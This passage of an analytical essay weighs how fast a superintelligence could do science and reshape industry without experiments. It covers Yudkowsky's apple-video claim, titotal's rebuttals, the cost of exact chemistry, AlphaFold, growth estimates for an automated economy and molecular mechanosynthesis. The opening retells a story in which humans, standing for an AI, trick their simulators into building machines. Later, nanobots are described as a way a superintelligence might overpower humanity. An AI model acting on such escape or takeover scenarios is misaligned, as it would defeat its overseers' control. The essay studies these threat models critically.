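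The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings running our universe as a simulation. The humans study the senders' science, trick one of them into mixing some vials, and so build tiny machines in the senders' world. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the senders. The humans stand for an AI and the senders for its makers.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

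A simple count makes this sound possible. Each binary digit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 30 perfectly informative digits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. An observer who rules out only a quarter of the possibilities with each digit needs about 72. A few video frames contain millions of digits, and one reader of the story guessed that a program for the known laws of physics would fit in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 digits.

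Forum users later tried a small version of the puzzle. One user posted a file of unexplained binary data and gave the others two weeks to work out the program that had generated it. They solved it in two days, and the organiser admitted that it was too easy because the file used a standard number format and recorded every step the program took.

### Two apples and a breeze

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, argued in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Einstein's equations without having deduced anything, so what matters is whether the video gives a reason to believe them. titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal, perhaps including that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions and that it speeds up as it falls. But later frames mostly repeat the earlier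 ones, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving only downwards, not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds if nothing else acted on them. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls it. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could also draw them together.

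Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident. The experimenter has to isolate the force from everything else that could move the balls.

### Why cleverness can't break a tie

The underlying problem is easiest to see in Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new data on the odds between two theories, A and B:

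odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A more intelligent reasoner can calculate the fraction more accurately, but it is still 1.

Suppose theory A is Newton's, in which the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre, and theory B says everything falls with the same constant acceleration. Over a one-metre drop, the apple positions they predict differ by roughly 50 nanometres. One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, 20,000 times that difference, so no ordinary video of the apple can distinguish the theories. The Moon's motion can, because the Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. Newton's theory therefore predicts an acceleration 3,600 times smaller,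 which is what astronomers find.

A preference for simple theories, like the one built into AIXI, determines which of the tied theories starts out more likely, but that may not be the true one. To explain the apple video with Newton's theory, the AI has to assume an unseen object more than 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. If theory B takes 100 fewer bits to write down, it starts out 2^100 times more likely, and no number of apple videos will reduce that advantage. Ten independent measurements could remove it if Newton's theory predicts each to one part in a thousand and theory B leaves them completely open, because each would then provide about ten bits of evidence for Newton's theory.

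Some readers replied to titotal that general relativity might seem simpler than Newton's theory to a mind used to the mathematics of curved space. This is plausible for someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but three frames of an apple do not supply that knowledge. titotal had also tricked readers by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

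Yudkowsky's claim holds only in a weak form. An ideal reasoner could have general relativity on its list of possible theories, but the video would give it almost no reason to favor that theory over the others. The example also has little practical importance, since an AI with internet access can read about general relativity in an encyclopedia. The same reasoning matters much more for facts that nobody has recorded. titotal gives the example of an AI that finds a note saying that a user's password is the name of their first cat. If a stranger chose the name, a week of chatting with the user reveals practically nothing about it.

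### Learning orbits without learning gravity

Even when the data do contain a law, a model that predicts well may not find it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. The model accurately predicted the paths of planets, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and tested it on the rest. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law, but it produced forces that fitted no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

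In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. The researchers gave it coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up. The new model fitted an ellipse to each orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces.

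An ellipse and a force law predict the same orbit, so the model's design determined which one it learned. But Liu and colleagues shortened the model's memory because they knew that, under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next. An AI studying unknown physics would have to guess which assumptions to build in, then check them against a different kind of data.

### Trading experiments for thought

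Yudkowsky now defends a more moderate position. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, accepts that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argues that a good enough reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. Such a reasoner can also run many tests at once and untangle the results, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

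Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory (the supplement says eight). It had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before the eclipse.

Mercury's orbit also supports the other side. The oddity amounts to 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers found it only because they had tracked the planet through telescopes for generations. Einstein could skip the experiment because other people had already made the measurements. Whether a superintelligence could skip the experiments for a new technology therefore depends on what existing records contain, and nobody knows everything that can be deduced from them.

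### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

An AI that knows the laws of physics could also try to calculate the result of an experiment. For chemistry and most materials, the relevant law is the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. Solving it exactly takes far too much computation.

The equation describes electrons by a wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel one another, describing them one at a time is not enough. If we divide space very coarsely, with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 in all, one electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and N need 1,000^N. titotal gives the example of salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so their wave function needs 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This counts only the memory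 needed to write the wave function down. Better exact methods need fewer numbers, but the computation they require generally still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is in principle enough to determine a system's lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid each other. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a fast, exact formula that worked for every case would make it possible to solve NP-hard problems quickly, so there probably isn't one.

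Coupled cluster is more accurate. It begins with each electron moving in the average field of the others, then adds corrections for pairs and triples of electrons that move together. The table shows how the usual versions scale, along with GW, a method for calculating the energies of electrons in materials. It assumes that each method takes one minute on a small system:

| Method | How the cost grows with system size N | Time for a system ten times larger |
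| --- | --- | --- |
| DFT | N³ | 17 hours |
| GW | N⁴ | 7 days |
| Coupled cluster with pairs and triples | N⁷ | 19 years |
| Exact, on the grid above, from 10 electrons to 100 | 1,000^N | At least 10^270 minutes |

The extra accuracy can matter a lot because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in that energy makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of five kilocalories per mole makes it wrong by a factor of several thousand. Coupled cluster is often within one kilocalorie per mole for small molecules with simple electronic structure, while ordinary DFT is often off by several.

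### What band gaps show

titotal worked on a problem of this kind, the calculation of band gaps. A band gap is a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. In a second essay, titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given crystal to within 1%. The simplest form of DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW that titotal discusses was still wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No existing method can guarantee 1% for every material, however long it runs.

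titotal concludes that nobody is entitled to assume a superintelligence would find a method that can. The accuracy that any computer can reach in a given time has some mathematical limit, and "there is no law of the universe" that puts useful tasks within it. Even a perfect calculation would describe an ideal crystal, while a real sample has impurities that someone has to measure.

The limit surely exists, but band gaps do not show where it is. One reader found it unlikely that physicists would still be using GW after another century of work, and there are already signs of progress. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network, Skala, to estimate the unknown part of the energy in DFT. For small molecules, it predicted the energy needed to pull all the atoms apart to within about one kilocalorie per mole, using roughly as much computation as ordinary DFT. They trained it mainly on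 slower, more accurate calculations, so this gain required more computation in advance but few new experiments. The same approach may not work for band gaps, or for materials unlike those in the training data.

Another reply is that engineers rarely need 1% accuracy for every material. titotal agrees that rough calculations help narrow thousands of candidate materials to a few worth making. An inventor can also choose a material whose behaviour is easy to calculate, or a design that still works if the calculation is somewhat wrong.

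*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a forum post, discusses whether an AI could design self-replicating machines the size of molecules without experiments. The main disagreement is over how far reasoning can replace them. The post grants that a good engineer's new circuit board often works the first time, but says this is because other people have already tested every chip on it, and no such catalogue of parts exists for molecular machines. A reader replied that only the basic parts need simulations that take a lot of computing power. Engineers calculate in detail how current flows through a transistor, then use much simpler rules to design a circuit with millions of them. This approach considerably reduces the number of experiments needed, though someone would still have to check that the first parts behave as calculated.

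### The protein-folding precedent

Yudkowsky recalls that in 2008 sceptics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. Their case seemed strong. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, and calculating the forces between its atoms exactly is infeasible.

Since 1994, researchers have measured progress in predicting protein shapes with a contest called CASP. Every two years, entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the winners in the early 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50 out of 100. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall, and its predictions were about as accurate as many laboratory measurements.

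The network learned from about 170,000 measured structures. For each new protein, it also used the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Amino acids that change together across many species are therefore probably close to each other, and enough such pairs determine the protein's shape.

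Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that a system far below superintelligence refuted the argument from intractability. An exact simulation of protein folding is still infeasible, but predicting the structures didn't require one. Anyone who says that a superintelligence can't predict something because the equations are too hard to solve must now also explain why no shortcut exists.

Sceptics can point out that this shortcut relied on decades of measurement. At a commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, measuring the 170,000 protein structures again would cost about $17 billion. Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about AI in medicine, think AI succeeded with proteins first because biologists had spent five decades building a carefully checked archive and had quick tests for new predictions. In whole organisms, a single test can take years. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime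 soon*, no AI can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body.

AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many of the others belong to stretches with no fixed shape. It was less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, and a single predicted shape does not show how a protein moves or what it does.

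AlphaFold needed experimentally determined protein structures for training, but it did not need a new experiment for each prediction. DeepMind has released over a thousand predictions for every structure in the training set, and each took minutes or hours instead of months in a laboratory. This precedent is encouraging for fields that already have a large, reliable archive or could build one cheaply, but it is little evidence about fields where the important measurements do not exist.

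### What later systems added

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. For some of these combinations, it was at least 50% more accurate than earlier methods. But Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, found signs that AlphaFold 3 and similar models had not learned why molecules stick together. The researchers replaced the amino acids that hold a small molecule in a protein's pocket. The models often still placed the molecule in that pocket, even when nothing was left to hold it or bulky amino acids filled the space. As with the planets, accurate predictions on familiar cases did not mean that the model had found the underlying law.

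Other systems design proteins that do not exist in nature. This can be easier than predicting how natural ones fold, since the designer can choose a sequence that folds stably and predictably. Yudkowsky had expected design to be easier. In 2008 he claimed only that a superintelligence could solve folding for specially chosen proteins, and he was surprised when AI solved so much of the general problem first.

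### Designs tested in the laboratory

Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, designed proteins to attach to 12 targets and tested the designs in the laboratory. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target, with an average of 46%. Previously, researchers had to screen thousands of candidates or more to find one that worked.

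Antibodies are harder to design. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) reports tests of up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs attached to their target. If each design had an independent 16% chance, 20 tries would produce at least one success for 97% of targets, but the company found a working antibody for only half. The failures were evidently not independent. The model seems to have made errors about some targets that affected all its designs for them, and finding those errors required a test.

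The success rate was lower for an entire virus. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write new genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 and got 16 working viruses. This is impressive because almost any random sequence of the same length, about 5,000 letters, would do nothing. Still, about 95% of the designs failed, even though the researchers had started from a well-studied natural virus and filtered the candidates by computer.

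AI can also run more experiments instead of avoiding them. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and reduced the cost by 40%. GPT-5 chose which mixtures to try next, but the improvement depended on the robots' measurements.

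These results suggest that better reasoning can reduce thousands of trials to dozens for simple, well-studied parts. None of them comes close to a complicated new system that works on the first try. The success rates may rise quickly, and a laboratory that can test 300 designs in parallel does not need most of them to work, but an agent with only one chance would be in a much worse position.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

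Sometimes the data for a discovery already exist, but nobody has examined them closely enough. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The search took some 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job.

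Claude's share of the discovery is in dispute. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

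In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. DNA databases record gene sequences from a huge number of organisms, and a sequence that resembles a known one offers a clue to its function. But many functions would fit the same clue, so someone has to make the enzymes and test what they do.

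## How fast could a superintelligence change the physical world?

After someone works out what an enzyme does, people still have to grow cells, run trials and build a factory before the discovery helps a patient. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to estimate how quickly a very capable AI could do this kind of work. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

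### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can hold a task back:

| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
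| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems; the chemistry of the human body | Better measuring tools, though these help little with chaos |
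| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials; people's habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to slow a powerful AI heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them. For biology, he guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times.

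His tenfold figure depends on the view that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers would make them much sooner. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene editor. This delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because biologists were short of data as well as ideas for much of that time. Nobody worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria until the mid-2000s, when enough genomes had been sequenced to show that parts of it match viral DNA.

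### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody can speed up soon dominates the total time. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, and AI can do nine years' worth of it a thousand times faster. Those nine years shrink to about three days, but the other year's work takes as long as before. The whole project goes 9.9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster.

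| Share of the work that AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 1,000 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

A new drug often takes about twelve years to develop, with perhaps five for discovery and animal tests, six for human trials and one for the regulator's review. If AI did the first five years' work a thousand times faster and changed nothing else, the drug would still take about seven years, only 1.7 times faster. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. Six of the eleven years saved would have to come from the trials and the review.

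Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good example of where the time goes when everyone is in a hurry. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December:

| Stage | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making doses and preparing the first trial | 63 |
| Early human trials, until the large trial began | 133 |
| The large trial and its analysis | 126 |
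| The regulator's review | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 days out of 342. The design was quick because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses.

### Can a smarter planner remove the slow steps?

Amdahl's formula assumes the slow part takes a fixed amount of time, but a good planner would try to shorten that part first. In the ten-year project, cutting the slow year to six months would raise the overall speed-up from about 10 times to about 20 times.

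Vaccine makers saved time in 2020 by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked and by preparing the large trials while the early ones were still running. The final analysis of Moderna's large trial came after 196 of about 30,000 participants had caught COVID-19, so twice as many participants would have roughly halved the wait for infections. But the two doses were 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Even with unlimited participants, the trial would have taken about 88 days instead of 126.

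Researchers could avoid waiting for infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but they would still have to wait to see whether side effects appeared. Amodei suggests that regulators should have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would have required accepting less safety data, so this part of the delay came from a judgement about risk.

More effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that raises survival by 20 percentage points needs about a sixteenth as many patients as one that raises it by 5. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because the outcome takes decades. A chemical marker in the blood that predicts lifespan would shorten the trials, but researchers would first have to confirm that the marker predicts lifespan, using either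 a long new study or blood samples stored decades ago.

In shipbuilding, planning removed most of the delay. In 1941 American yards took about 230 days to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Two years later the average was around 40 days, and one yard had launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel. Much of the gain came from building large sections elsewhere at the same time and welding them together on the slipway.

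Chip factories offer less room for this. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Construction can go faster. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai produced its first cars within a year of groundbreaking. But making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, so ten rounds of changes, each based on finished chips from the previous round, would take about two and a half years. Engineers already shorten this by testing a few layers at a time and trying many variants at once.

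*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, predicts, for example, that an AI asked to invent a fusion power plant would start from known ways of confining hot gas, run imperfect simulations and then plan experiments, much as people do. Fusion experiments have been very slow to build. The partners in ITER, an international test reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research in 2034.

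Engineers have found a partial way around this. The fusion power from a given volume of gas rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field produces about 16 times as much fusion power. Using newer superconductors to create a stronger field, an American company designed a test reactor called SPARC with about a fortieth of ITER's volume and began building it in 2021. A superintelligence could have had the same idea in 2006, but it would have had to develop a way to make enough superconducting tape, or wait for one. A smarter planner can often shorten a serial bottleneck, but the shortcut may depend on another industry that also takes time to grow.

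### How fast can things copy themselves?

An AI that controls a few factories can use them to build more. How soon it could have a large industry depends on the doubling time, and living things double far faster than any factory:

| What doubles | Time to double |
| --- | --- |
| *E. coli* bacteria in rich broth | 20 minutes |
| Fruit flies with plenty of food | About a day |
| *Wolffia microscopica*, a tiny floating plant | About 30 hours |
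| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during their booms | About 2 years |
| The world's industrial robots, most recently | 6 years |
| The world economy, at 3% growth a year | 23 years |

Nothing keeps up these rates for long. If one *E. coli* cell and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but in practice they run out of food within hours.

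Bacteria in broth also have ready-made nutrients, which make growth easier. *Wolffia* is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It proves that a solar-powered machine made of common elements can copy itself in little more than a day.

Today's industry can't do anything like this, partly because its parts take so much energy to make. A silicon solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. An industry that ran only on such panels and used all their energy to make more would double in about eight months (a year times the natural logarithm of 2). *Wolffia* recovers the energy in its tissue within a couple of days, because it is thin, lacks glass and metal, and grows without a furnace. Much faster industrial growth would therefore require different materials and processes as well as better management.

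### Could an automated industry double every year?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth to begin with AI directing human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run organisations and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The factors overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they already have good workers and equipment. A factory with twice as many workers also needs more machines to double its output.

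Robots would remove the limit on the number of workers. To estimate how fast robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar compare the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment they used (misprinted as billions in the paper). If all that output went into new factories, manufacturers could build the equivalent of the existing ones in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less, though elsewhere in the paper they suggest a few years.

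This method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, along with the equipment each one owns. It replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without any running short of supplies. At that rate, the industries double in size in about a year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays.

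An automated economy would grow faster than today's mainly because it would reinvest more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories is of little use if nobody can staff them. But a robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

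Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Growth would also be slower if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

If robots can't do one task in twenty, Binder argues, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but that can't be confirmed from the tables.

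He also argues that scarce minerals would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would matter little. But a calculation based mainly on costs can easily miss long delays. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that new mines had taken more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to production. Much of that time goes on exploration, finance and permits, which an AI might speed up.

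Both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. If it can, a first doubling in one to several years seems reasonable.

### Could doubling times fall to days?

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became half as expensive, which would let robots multiply twice as fast. They conclude that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks.

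Suppose industrial output takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so output would become infinite after six years. Some physical limit, most obviously energy, has to stop this growth before then. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If industry's energy use grew in proportion to its output and it could use a twentieth of that sunlight, output could double only nine times. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to about six and a half weeks.

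Davidson and Hadshar get faster rates because they start from the number of humanoid robots that companies had built, which was under 100,000 and leaves room for about 30 doublings. The doubling time falls to a few hours under their middle assumption and to less than a second under their most aggressive one. No process could assemble human-sized robots that quickly, so the learning trend can't continue that far. They acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the whole system.

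Six and a half weeks would still be very fast, and industry would have grown about 500-fold in just over five years. But that depends on a learning rate taken from the whole economy, which may not apply to robots.

### Molecular nanotechnology

A technology that could reproduce as fast as bacteria and make as wide a range of products as a factory would make most of these estimates obsolete. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that such a technology is possible. Chemists normally mix substances and let their molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed using tiny machines to press reactive molecules together at precise locations, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. A desktop "nanofactory" would then use conveyors and robot arms to assemble the resulting parts into larger ones, and could build another nanofactory.

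*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters about whether molecular assemblers could work. Drexler argued that a machine with parts a million times smaller can repeat its movements a million times as often, and that each device could perform around a million reactions a second. If each reaction placed a pair of atoms, one device would need about 800 billion years to place the 5 × 10^25 or so atoms in a kilogram of carbon, while 300 trillion devices could do it in a day. Drexler's proposal therefore works only if the machines can build more machines.

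Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought such machines were impossible. He argued that controlling every atom in a reaction would take more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, since the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins position reactive molecules without fingers.

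Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, where they can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He accepted that a robot arm could force two molecules to react, but thought they would usually react the wrong way. He said the reactions that worked reliably might make up "a very, very short list".

### From diamond to silicon

Yudkowsky has used nanotechnology as an example of how a superintelligence might overpower humanity. He describes "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so his wider argument does not depend on these machines.

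titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at how far researchers had got. A project called the Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to sell working nanofactories by 2030. Almost all its work consisted of calculations, including simulations of a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one study, the version with germanium atoms failed four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time. A later study predicted that the germanium tool would work reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also suggested that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

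The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. The team then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever worked.

Some of that assessment is now out of date. In May 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the process:

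1. The researchers cover a surface with upright molecules, each of which carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.
2. They use a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from a flat silicon chip, which leaves a reactive site where they want the carbon.
3. They remove the iodine from one molecule, switch off the voltage, and lower the chip towards the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.
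4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip away, the molecule breaks and leaves the carbon behind.
5. They use another molecule to take an image of the result.

The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers also arranged nine pairs in an X and joined two pairs into a chain of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so about 70% of attempts at the whole sequence should succeed.

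*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) reports work by the same company on bare silicon, where the tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. In many other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The result depends on which bond breaks first, and the calculated strengths of two of the competing bonds differed by only 0.03 electronvolts (about 0.7 kilocalories per mole), which is within the usual error of even very good chemical calculations. The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which made one bond stronger. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

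These results count heavily against Smalley's claim that mechanical positioning can't produce predictable reactions without water. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a website that supports cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), also finds substantial support for Drexler but says nobody has built an assembler. Smalley may still be right that only a short list of reactions can be done this way. So far the list includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms.

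These experiments are still very far from a nanofactory. The carbon placements took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvins, one at a time, and each molecule could deliver its carbon only once. With a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without an error about once in 1,400 tries. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%, which is far too high for a machine with billions of atoms. The researchers can see and fix some errors, and in one case they removed a stray silicon atom, but they do this by hand.

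A superintelligence might get further by starting with biology. Drexler suggested using molecular machines that work in liquid to build better ones, and Yudkowsky has described a similar route through custom proteins. titotal doubted that a flexible biological machine would hold a tool more precisely than a computer-controlled microscope does. But cells can make proteins in far larger numbers than anyone can make microscopes.

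No known law of physics forbids Drexler's machines, but nobody has demonstrated most of the steps needed to build them. A tenfold speed-up in research would cut titotal's guess of 60 years to six, though the technology may never work. It is reasonable to plan for the possibility of nanotechnology, but nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to show that a superintelligence would have it within weeks.

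### Is everything that physics permits achievable?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no law forbade a change but no amount of knowledge could bring it about, that failure would itself be a regularity in nature that scientists could test and explain, so it would amount to a law of nature.

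If Deutsch is right, most of Amodei's limiting factors are problems that people or machines could eventually solve. The history of mechanosynthesis gives Deutsch's view some support, since chemists now do something a Nobel Prize winner had called impossible.

But his claim sets no limit on time or resources. No law of physics forbids checking every round trip through 30 cities, and any programmer knows how to do it, but a fast computer would need far longer than the age of the universe. The phrase "given the right knowledge" also leaves out the time needed to get that knowledge. Deutsch thinks knowledge grows when people guess explanations and then criticise and test them, and some of those tests can't be done until cells grow or someone builds a reactor.

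Deutsch also argues that people can in principle understand anything any other mind could, given enough time and memory. On that view, a superintelligence and a human civilisation could eventually build the same things, differing only in how long they took and how many resources they needed.

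## How much power does a limited advantage give?

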